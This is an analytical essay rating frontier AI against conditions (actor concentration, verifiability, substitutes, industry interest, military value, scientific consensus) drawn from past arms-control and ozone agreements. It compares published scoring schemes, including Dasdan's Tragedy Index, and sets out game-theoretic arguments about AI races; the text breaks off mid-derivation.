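# Rating Advanced AI Against the Conditions That Made Past Technology Governance Succeed

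## Six conditions drawn from past technology agreements

States have tried to limit dangerous technologies by agreement since at least the nineteenth century, with very uneven results. Industry has almost stopped making the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, fewer than American leaders feared in 1960, but together they keep about 12,000 warheads. Early rules on submarine warfare and aerial bombing broke down in the world wars. Researchers compare such cases to find conditions, meaning features of a technology or of the politics around it that accompany successful governance. In recent years they have applied this method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They disagree sharply about whether a regime (the rules, institutions and practices by which states or firms govern a technology) could hold for it.

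Six conditions recur across several overlapping lists in this literature: actor concentration, verifiability, substitutes, industry interest, military value and scientific consensus. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, drew on weapons restrictions from papal bans on the crossbow to modern missile treaties. They judge how desirable a limit is by weighing the weapon's military value against its horribleness. How feasible it is depends on clear rules, the ability to comply and to verify, and the number of countries needed. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. His factors include agreement about the risks, the resources a developer needs, and physical assets that an authority can control. Substitutes and industry interest come mostly from environmental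 cases.

The choice of these six conditions is partly a matter of taste. The think tank CNAS (2022) reports a quite different list of six by the legal scholar Sean Watts: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Good evidence supports clarity, which Lamberth and Scharre stress. Enemies can keep a rule like "no gas" without negotiating, while "no bombing of civilian areas" failed in 1940 after German crews bombed central London by mistake.

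### What each condition means

Actor concentration is how few states or firms must take part for a rule to work. Each additional party is one more to persuade and one more that could cheat. The clearest example is the limits that Washington and Moscow placed on their own missiles. Those treaties had intricate rules, and Lamberth and Scharre think they could work partly because only two parties had to agree.

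Verifiability is how well one party can check that another is keeping the rules. A government that cannot check has to assume the worst about its rivals, which makes restraint look foolish. But checking involves a transparency trade-off, because access that proves compliance also reveals secrets a rival could exploit. The clearest example of weak verifiability is the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union violated the whole time it was a party.

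A substitute is another way to get what the restricted technology provides. Where a good one exists, the forgone benefits (what people give up under a restriction) are small. Ozone protection is the standard example, because refrigerators and spray cans kept working after manufacturers changed the chemicals inside them.

Industry interest is whether the firms that make a technology stand to gain or lose from limits on it. Those firms know the technology better than regulators do, and governments often adopt their position. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post that collects passages from secondary accounts, gives DuPont as an example. The company made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but they accounted for only 3% of its sales. The United States opposed a ban on CFCs until 1986, when DuPont had alternatives to sell,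 and then led the push for it. DuPont changed sides because it had a substitute, so the ozone case cannot show the effect of industry interest by itself.

Military value is the advantage a weapon gives to whoever has it. States readily give up weapons they can do without. Lamberth and Scharre point out that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet most governments have renounced gas, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. Gas had disappointed its users because masks reduced its effect, the wind blew it back on the troops who released it, and it killed some 91,000 soldiers in the First World War, far fewer than artillery and machine guns did.

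Scientific consensus means that experts agree that a technology causes a given harm, and roughly how much. Without it, any government that would lose from a restriction can dispute the need for one. After researchers discovered the ozone hole in 1985, the public, business and political leaders came to accept that the problem was severe and urgent.

Consensus about a threat is not enough to make an agreement succeed, though. Cass Sunstein's 2007 essay, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, compares the Montreal Protocol on ozone with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Both addressed problems widely regarded as the world's largest environmental threats, but only the Montreal Protocol worked well. Sunstein attributes the difference to national self-interest. By its own cost-benefit analysis, the United States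 would have gained from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country had, but the same kind of analysis showed that it would lose by complying with Kyoto even if every other party complied.

### Four regimes side by side

The table rates four cases on the six conditions. For the three kinds of weapon, the entries on verifiability, substitutes and military value follow *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), which presents them as Dasdan's own qualitative assessment. The entries on actor concentration use his ratings of entry barriers, meaning how hard it is to acquire the weapon, as a proxy. The other entries are looser judgments from the histories.

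| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreements | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968); US-Soviet limits (from 1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| Actor concentration | High: 18 firms made most CFCs | High: very costly to enter | Moderate | Moderate |
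| Verifiability | Fairly good: few producers, emissions measurable in the air | Good: materials and facilities are observable | Good at declared sites | Poor: no verification regime |
| Substitutes | Yes | Partial | Yes, conventional arms | Yes, conventional arms |
| Industry interest | In favor, once firms had alternatives | Mixed: little profit in bombs, large civil power sector | Large civilian industry that stays in business | Wary of inspection |
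| Military value | Negligible | High | Limited | Limited |
| Scientific consensus | Strong after 1985 | Danger plain after 1945 | Danger plain after 1915 | Danger not in dispute |

Scientific consensus, the bottom row, explains little about the weapons agreements, because nobody doubted that bombs and chlorine gas kill. It matters where the harm is invisible, delayed or theoretical.

Of the four regimes, Montreal has the best record. It has largely ended the production and use of the chemicals it covers. Atmospheric scientists discovered its best-known violation in 2018, when they detected a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

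Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than most people expected. John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. As of 2023, nine states had nuclear weapons, and only three had acquired them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. South Africa and three former Soviet republics gave theirs up. Some states still violated the treaty. Libya had a secret program, which it abandoned in 2004, and North Korea left the treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006.

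In the current case, Iran, an opposition group exposed a hidden nuclear program in 2002, and a 2015 deal limited it. The United States withdrew from that deal in 2018, while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. After American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, Iran refused inspectors access to the bombed sites. In September 2026, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the referral, and each can veto any action in the Council. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that by November Iranian lawmakers were debating withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

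The nuclear record is weaker on disarmament, and it is getting worse. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026) gives a world total of 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, down from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But the research institute SIPRI attributes the continuing decline solely to the dismantling of retired American and Russian warheads, and the number of weapons ready for use is rising. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* points out that only those two countries have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals. Russia halted inspections under their last treaty, New START, in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) notes that nothing has replaced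 it.

The chemical weapons regime is strong, but not every member has complied. The convention has 193 member states and gives inspectors wide powers, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the other members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia protected it in the Security Council. The United States has also accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

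The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 parties, but it also had the worst known violation of the four agreements. The Soviet program Biopreparat ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people, and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. The West learned the program's scale from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol. According to Wasil and colleagues, it objected that inspections might expose proprietary information and that a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites.

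Chemical and biological weapons have similar ratings on most rows of the table but very different ones on verifiability, so this pair is the best evidence that inspection matters, though it is only one pair. Biopreparat is evidence against any simple rule about military value, since the Soviet Union spent heavily on a weapon that most analysts consider marginal. Syria used gas despite having inspectors; inspection can expose a violation, but someone still has to punish it.

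### What counts as success

Whether these regimes succeeded depends on what counts as success, which could mean that states sign an agreement, that they change their behavior, or that the feared harm does not happen. Lamberth and Scharre use behavior as the measure and treat success as a spectrum, with most agreements somewhere in the middle. On their reading, legal form has little effect on the result. Without any formal agreement, the superpowers refrained from deploying neutron bombs, whereas binding treaties did not prevent the use of gas in the First World War.

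Judged by behavior, the biological convention is a warning against treating verification as optional, even though its 187 parties would put it near the top of a ranking by signatures. New START shows the opposite gap between formal commitment and behavior, since some restraint may have outlasted the treaty. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, both Russia and the United States said they would stay within the numerical limits. After the treaty lapsed, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

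Harm avoided is the measure people care about most, but it is the hardest to use because it requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Paul Scharre, in a 2018 book excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, credits fear of retaliation more than law, noting that Japan used gas against China, which had none, and that Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers. It is similarly hard to judge how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to the small number of nuclear states, because alliances, export controls, sanctions and inspections all worked against the spread of nuclear weapons.

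The choice matters a great deal for AI. A handful of violators in fifty years is a good record if the aim is to slow the spread of a weapon, but it might count as failure if a single violator could do irreversible damage. Analysts who agree on every fact in the table can therefore draw opposite lessons from it.

### How developers make a frontier model

Rating AI on these conditions requires some idea of how developers make it, because each stage offers something different to count, inspect or restrict.

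The process starts with chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. Companies such as Nvidia design them, and a few specialized factories manufacture them. An AI developer, or a cloud company working for it, installs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers, which are large buildings with heavy cooling and enough power for a town. Fast cables link the chips so that they work as one machine. Compute is the field's word for the computing power used to train or run a model.

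The next step is the training run, the computation that produces the model. The model begins as a huge set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. Software gives it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of words, for weeks or months. In further rounds of training, the developer rewards answers that people prefer or solutions that a program verifies as correct. Nobody programs the model's abilities line by line, so developers learn much of what it can do by testing it afterward.

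An AI model is a file of numbers called parameters. To deploy it, the developer usually loads copies onto its own servers and lets customers send requests over the Internet. Some developers instead publish the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run. A competitor can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation.

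Dasdan rates entry barriers as high at the frontier and lower for copying and deploying existing models. Vermeer found that physical and nonphysical assets need different kinds of governance, and a frontier model involves both. An inspector can visit a data center and count its chips, but a copy of the weights fits on ordinary storage drives, so once it has been taken elsewhere the inspector has no comparable object to look for.

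## Published ratings of AI and how they are calculated

Anyone rating AI on conditions like these first has to decide what to rate, because chips, training runs, weights and finished products are very different. Researchers have made different choices, and have also used different conditions and past cases. Most give their verdict only in words, but Dasdan calculates a score.

### Verdicts in words

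Much of Lamberth and Scharre's evidence comes from the industrial age. Between 1868 and 1938, the leading military powers met more than 15 times to discuss limits on weapons such as submarines, aircraft and gas, with modest results. Lamberth and Scharre apply their tests of desirability and feasibility to AI in words, without scores. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), their 2022 report for CNAS relied on the same two tests.

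AI does poorly on feasibility. A rule of "no AI" would be about as unclear as "no industrialization" would have been in the nineteenth century, because people disagree about what AI is. The technology is widespread, so many countries would have to agree. Compliance would be hard to verify because a weapon that uses AI can look just like one that doesn't, and a state could change the software after an inspection. Whether states would want a limit depends on the military use, though many armed forces already see AI as transformative. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable but that narrower limits might hold. They think restricting large-scale computing hardware could be particularly effective when developers train a model. Because their subject is military AI, their point about hardware is the most relevant to frontier models.

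Parts of this 2023 judgment are now out of date. Lamberth and Scharre expected that American export controls on chips would lock China out of the most advanced AI if they succeeded. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, and Dasdan notes that its reported performance suggests a lead in AI may not last. Lamberth and Scharre also advised that weapons are easier to ban before armed forces depend on them. By late 2025, according to accounts Dasdan cites, some Ukrainian drones could pursue and strike a target without further human involvement once they had locked on to it. Ideas about verification have also advanced. Lamberth and Scharre listed four broad approaches, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment, though no treaty uses this proposal.

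Vermeer, writing for the research organization RAND, gave each of four past technologies a yes or no on four questions: whether it poses security or safety risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, whether it is hard to compete in developing it, and whether it involves physical assets that an authority can control. Nuclear technology got four yeses. Encryption products are risky and dual-use, but they are easy to develop and involve no physical assets to control, and American export controls failed to stop their spread. The Internet posed no obvious danger when it began. He rated genetic engineering as it stood in 1975, when the field was risky and easy to enter but involved physical materials and a small community of scientists who agreed on the dangers.

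Vermeer's table has no column for AI. Instead, he describes three possible futures and matches each to a precedent. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on controllable hardware, parts of nuclear governance may suit it, including an international agency. If it poses little risk, the private standards bodies that run the Internet are a better model. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and suggests that trusted scientific bodies build agreement on rules, as they did for genetic engineering. This sensibly avoids claiming too much, but it leaves the rating to whoever judges which conditions AI meets. Dasdan's split rating of entry barriers, for instance, would put AI in both the first and third futures.

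Vermeer also found in 2024 that AI lacked the agreement about risk that had helped the geneticists. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that governments still have no settled aims for military AI. It concludes that it may be too early for arms control and discusses confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits.

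### One scheme, two opposite verdicts

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) has the most systematic comparison. It leaves most political factors aside and rates technologies on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, judged by the technology's physical characteristics, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, judged by its range of uses and its cost per unit. Together, the two features determine how severe the transparency trade-off is, because inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and whatever they see reveals more when integration is high.

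They applied the scheme to 24 technologies, which they present as every kind of weapon or weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. Long-range ballistic missiles were easy to tell from civilian rockets once the technology matured, and they had few uses, so the superpowers could limit them without much trouble over information. Warships had many uses, but anyone could see their guns and armor, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. The same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but nuclear sites are isolated from the rest of a country's forces and industry, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else.

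Anti-satellite weapons had both problems by the 1970s, since ordinary spacecraft could hide them and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Talks failed repeatedly, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that the disclosures from inspections could create an unacceptable risk. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two problems the "dead zone". They found that agreements failed to emerge for almost every technology in it, including cyber weapons and recent drones. They expect the same for AI, because military AI systems will probably look just like civilian ones.

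Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same two features and reach the opposite verdict. They rate only a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the state's economy, the conditions under which verification has worked before. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage.

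The ratings differ partly because they cover different things, a secret national project in one case and the AI inside a drone in the other. But the favorable rating also assumes that outsiders can tell a superintelligence project from a commercial one, which is open to doubt. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) applies distinguishability to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It finds a dual-use problem at every stage, from inputs and capabilities to use and deployment, because the same data, algorithms and compute serve civilian and military ends. Companies already do very large training runs and sell the results to the public, so an outsider who saw a huge data center at work would need more information to know which kind of project it was.

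### Dasdan's dimensions and his Tragedy Index

Dasdan rates AI twice, by different methods. In one, he compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, and concludes that AI compares unfavorably on most of them. He judges AI's strategic value to be extreme, and both military and economic, while the weapons' value is mainly military. AI's civilian and military uses are inseparable, its software is hard to observe, and it has no close substitute. Leading in AI brings prestige, whereas chemical and biological weapons carry a taboo. Entry barriers are mixed. The last dimension is time. The comprehensive treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons came decades after the weapons were first used, and he conjectures that governments will have less time to act on AI.

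The other method is the Tragedy Index, which grades coordination problems of many kinds. Its five dimensions come from a game-theoretic account of why parties who would all gain from restraint still fail to show it:

- C1, the number and variety of actors;
- C2, the size and reach of the harm that each actor's choice does to the others;
- C3*, the strength of the incentive to break ranks when others do;
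- C4, the size of the loss to everyone if nobody cooperates;
- C5, the severity of the obstacles to enforcement.

He gives each dimension a grade and turns the grade into a number: 10 for Low, 100 for Medium, 1,000 for High and 10,000 for Extreme, with zero if the problem is absent. The Index, written ι, is the geometric mean of the five numbers, which means that he multiplies them and takes the fifth root:

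$$\iota = (I_1 \times I_2 \times I_3 \times I_4 \times I_5)^{1/5}$$

A higher score is worse. AI has two High ratings and three Extreme ratings, so its score is the fifth root of 1,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000, or about 3,981, the highest of his ten cases.

| Case | C1 | C2 | C3* | C4 | C5 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |
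| Nuclear-age security rivalry | Low | Extreme | High | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Bank runs | Extreme | High | High | Medium | High | 1,000 |
| Antibiotic resistance | Extreme | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 398 |
| Working hours and productivity | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 251 |
| Space debris | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 158 |
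| Shared pastures | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 100 |
| Public goods | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 40 |
| Helmets in ice hockey | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | 16 |

The AI row refers to future systems at or beyond human-level general intelligence. For today's competition over capabilities, Dasdan assumes the losses would be major but recoverable and offers a milder profile of four Highs and one Extreme, which gives a rating of about 1,585.

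These figures come from his November 2026 revision, which corrected the Index's arithmetic, so scores from earlier versions are out of date. Proof-checking software has since confirmed the calculations but cannot confirm the grades, which are his own judgments. He describes the Index as a heuristic whose scores don't measure how likely failure is or how long it would last.

The fourfold gap between AI and the next three cases comes largely from making each grade worth ten times the one below, a choice that Dasdan calls somewhat arbitrary. AI's average grade is 3.6, counting Low as 1 and Extreme as 4, and the average for the other three is 3.0. If each grade were worth only double the one below, AI would score about 1.5 times as high as climate change.

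The gap consists of three one-grade steps across five dimensions, and at least one is open to question. He grades the obstacles to enforcement as Extreme, meaning enforcement is infeasible with existing means, but in his own eight-dimension comparison he describes large-scale compute as partly observable. If he graded the obstacles High instead, the same formula would give about 2,500.

The treatment of collective loss is odder, because the score rises with how much everyone stands to lose from a race, even though a larger loss also gives everyone a stronger reason to keep a bargain. Dasdan acknowledges this. The Index therefore partly measures how much is at stake, and a reader who takes it as a measure of difficulty alone will be too pessimistic about any problem with catastrophic stakes.

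A high score also does not show that a problem cannot be solved, because he grades each case as it stood before any remedy. Bank runs score the same as climate change, even though deposit insurance has removed insured depositors' reason to join a run. The ten cases leave out ozone, chemical weapons and biological weapons, which would have made a better test, since ozone and climate had such different outcomes.

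### Which work rates which condition

The table compares these works with the six conditions. Many entries are translations because the works use different terms. Vermeer, for example, asks about barriers to entry rather than the number of actors.

| | Lamberth and Scharre | Vaynman and Volpe | Vermeer | Katzke and Futerman | Dasdan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they rate | Military AI | AI in general, mainly military | Generative AI | A superintelligence project | Human-level AI and beyond |
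| Method | Judgment in words | Two features, each low or high | Yes/no table for past cases, scenarios for AI | Two features, as in Vaynman and Volpe | Eight dimensions in words; five grades and a score |
| Actor concentration | Unfavorable, but better for chips | Not rated | Indirectly, by barriers to entry; future left open | Favorable: only well-resourced states | Mixed barriers to entry; number of actors graded High |
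| Verifiability | Poor, with some possible methods | Very poor | Indirectly, by controllable assets; left open | Good | Poor; compute partly observable |
| Substitutes | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | None |
| Industry interest | Not rated | Not rated | Discussed, not rated | Not rated | Not rated separately |
| Military value | Varies by use, widely seen as high | Set aside on purpose | Noted, not graded | Assumed to be decisive | Extreme |
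| Scientific consensus | Not rated | Not rated | Lacking | Not rated | Not rated |

None of these works rates AI on all six conditions. They give verifiability the most attention. Only Dasdan rates substitutes, and no work rates industry interest separately, although private companies build nearly all frontier models. Anyone who wants a single score across the six would therefore have to supply some of the ratings themselves and decide how to combine them.

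### Three ways to combine ratings

The simplest method is to average the scores, which assumes that strength on one condition fully makes up for weakness on another. The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, also lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, but a very low score lowers the result sharply and a single zero makes it zero. The third method uses the lowest score as the overall rating, on the view that an agreement fails at its weakest point whatever its other merits.

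An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose an analyst scores a technology from 0 to 1 on six conditions, with higher scores more favorable to governance, and gives it 0.7 for actor concentration, 0.4 for verifiability, 0.1 for substitutes, 0.4 for industry interest, 0.1 for military value (low because the technology is so useful in war) and 0.5 for scientific consensus. The average is about 0.37. The product is 0.00056, and its sixth root is about 0.29. The lowest score is 0.1.

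The choice of method matters even more when the analyst asks what to improve. The lower rows of this table change one or two of the invented scores and leave the rest unchanged.

| Invented scores | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| Verifiability doubled to 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Substitutes doubled to 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
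| Substitutes and military value both doubled to 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

If the rating is the average of the scores, improving verification is the best of these investments. If it is the geometric mean, doubling any score helps equally, so the best investment is in whichever score is easiest to double. If it is the lowest score, improving verification does not raise the rating until the scores for substitutes and military value both rise.

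Each of Dasdan's grades stands for an intensity that is a power of ten, so his Index, the geometric mean of the intensities, ranks cases exactly as a plain average of the grades would. A small number of actors can therefore offset nearly impossible enforcement in the score. He chose the geometric mean so that one extreme condition would not outweigh moderate trouble on all five. A case with one Extreme and four Lows scores about 40, below the shared pastures, while the ordinary average of the same intensities would be about 2,000.

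Other methods would change the middle of his ranking. Antibiotic resistance scores about 40% as high as climate change on the Index, but it would score about 86% as high if he had averaged the intensities. If he had used the worst grade in each row, five of the ten cases would tie at Extreme. AI ranks first or ties for first under all three methods, so its top position depends on his grades rather than his formula.

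The historical record does not show which method is right. An analyst in 1960 who rated technologies by their weakest condition would have expected governance of nuclear weapons to fail because of their military value, and would not have predicted how slowly they spread. Biological weapons have good substitutes and limited military value, so an analyst who averaged the conditions would have had little concern about them and would not have foreseen Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program.

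### How far to trust the ratings

With six conditions and only four well-documented regimes, many different sets of weights would fit the outcomes equally well, and nothing in the record would show which set to apply to AI.

The researchers also knew how their cases had ended. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance. That is a good reason to examine them, but it does not make them a fair sample of what works. Vaynman and Volpe avoid this problem by including every technology, which is the best answer so far to the charge of cherry-picking. They still had to rate each technology themselves, knowing the outcome, and decide when it had changed enough to need a new rating, as they did for long-range rockets around 1970.

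Even the outcomes are open to dispute. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) and Lamberth and Scharre both count the ban on biological weapons as an arms control success, but anyone who gives more weight to the Soviet program would call it a failure. That would change the lesson about verification, because the ban is the main example of a treaty without inspectors.

The conditions are also not independent. DuPont had an interest in a ban on CFCs because it had a substitute, and a weapon with a good substitute has less military value almost by definition. The two scores of 0.1 in the invented example might therefore be a single fact counted twice. Merging them raises the average from 0.37 to 0.42 and the geometric mean from 0.29 to 0.35, although nothing about the technology has changed. Dasdan's eight dimensions have the same weakness. Strategic value, the convergence of military and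 economic motives, and dual use all largely reflect AI's usefulness to both armies and businesses, so counting the unfavorable dimensions exaggerates the case against AI.

Scores also depend heavily on who gives them. Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as hard to distinguish because they consider what an outsider can tell without inspections. Dasdan calls it observable because he considers materials that inspectors can track. Both ratings are reasonable, but they can't be meaningfully combined in one table. Small errors in the scores matter too. If every score in the invented example could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the average could lie anywhere from 0.27 to 0.47 and the geometric mean anywhere from zero to 0.41, so reporting either to two decimal places is misleading.

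The ratings can also change quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which even rival governments cooperated deeply and fairly fast. A rating of political will from the month before either event would have been out of date a month later.

### The nuclear analogy and its defenders

Many works in this literature draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and Hatz reviewed 43 of them. Critics object that the two technologies are too different, because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop very quickly. They also note that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to convince everyone of the danger. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that enrichment plants scatter particles that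 inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent.

Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike. Nuclear history has given researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, which they can use to describe how AI differs. They can also draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. A scheme that locked in one country's lead in AI would invite the same response. Because statesmen once seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb, people today can propose something equally ambitious for AI without sounding absurd. Hatz also considers it useful in itself to find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

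Baker gives a more direct defense on verification. He accepts the differences but notes that nuclear inspectors also dealt with dual-use equipment and sensitive information. According to Hatz, Baker thinks verifying AI could become about as manageable as the nuclear problems states have already solved, if states focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. This claim concerns one condition, and engineers can test it by building the methods.

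These replies make a convincing case for studying nuclear history, but they give little support to the scores. Hatz repeats other researchers' warnings that the nuclear age is a single case, that its records may be biased, and that nobody can rerun it to see which condition made the difference. A case that differs from AI in most respects can still provide a warning or a new idea, but a numerical forecast depends on the conditions working for AI roughly as they worked before, which the critics dispute.

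## Why pessimists expect agreements on AI to fail

Whatever scores AI receives, pessimists expect agreements to fail because states and firms give up technologies they do not much want, and nearly all of them want AI. Poison gas and CFCs fit this pattern. AI could raise output across a whole economy and improve most of what an army does, so pessimists see little reason for anyone to give it up.

History gives the pessimists some support. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear case of major powers holding back from a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The superpowers capped their nuclear arsenals but kept improving the weapons. The researchers still think it is too early to say which kind of regime would be most feasible for AI.

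Lamberth and Scharre call arms control "the exception, rather than the rule" among competing states. Many existing treaties have no means of enforcement. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. States have kept some agreements that nobody checked, so this figure doesn't show how often they cheat.

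### A dilemma with five conditions

Dasdan makes the argument using game theory. In his account, an actor "cooperates" by keeping to an agreed restraint on AI and "defects" by departing from it. The dimensions of his Tragedy Index correspond to five conditions: (1) there are several independent actors, (2) each defection harms others, (3) each actor does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, (4) every actor is worse off when all defect than when all cooperate, and (5) enforcement is weak.

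A small example with two countries shows how this works. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan proves that the third and fourth conditions are enough to produce it with any number of actors. The only equilibrium, an outcome in which no actor gains by changing course alone, is then for everyone to race. The proof does not use weak enforcement, but weak enforcement matters because it stops the actors from signing a contract that would change the payoffs.

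Applied to AI, the third condition means that a developer can take the market by accelerating if its rivals hold back, and has to follow or become obsolete if they accelerate. Dasdan points out that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause did not lead to one, despite thousands of signatures. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument against a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the think tank noted that the head of Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the call appeared. The think tank concluded that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That may be right, but it only shows the disadvantage of holding back alone, and doesn't settle whether two countries could hold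 back together.

The fourth condition is also open to challenge, because a country that expects to win may prefer the race to any agreement. Dasdan replies that an AI nobody can control would harm the winner too, that nobody knows who will win, and that a lead may not last.

His first reply creates a problem for the argument, though. If racing is dangerous enough to make the winner regret it, then racing against a rival who holds back may not be worthwhile, and the third condition fails. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives each side a payoff of 5 if neither races, 3 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. With those payoffs, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back as well. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both race. Dasdan accepts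 that AI may be a problem of this kind and says he has argued for the third condition without deriving it.

Roussel and colleagues try to find where one game turns into the other. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the result depends mostly on how bad each state thinks losing control of AI would be compared with the benefits of winning. If both states think the harm would be small, a race is the only stable outcome. As the perceived harm grows, a joint pause becomes stable too, and eventually both states would pause without any assurance about the other. Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing. A pessimist can accept all of this and still expect a race, because distrust alone is enough to cause one in a trust dilemma.

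### When the threat of retaliation is enough

The payoff table describes a single choice, but governments would face that choice repeatedly and could punish any government that cheated. This can make restraint worthwhile even in a true prisoner's dilemma.

Let *T* be the payoff per period for defecting alone, *R* the payoff for joint restraint and *P* the payoff for joint defection. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. Suppose that the other side discovers cheating after *k* periods and then retaliates permanently by defecting forever. A government that keeps the agreement gets *R* in every period, which is worth

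$$R + dR + d^2R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-d}$$

A government that cheats gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* in every period after that:

$$\frac{T(1-d^k) + P\,d^k}{1-d}$$

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when the first amount is no smaller than the second, so that $R \ge T(1-d^k) + P\,d^k$. Rearranging gives

$$d^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

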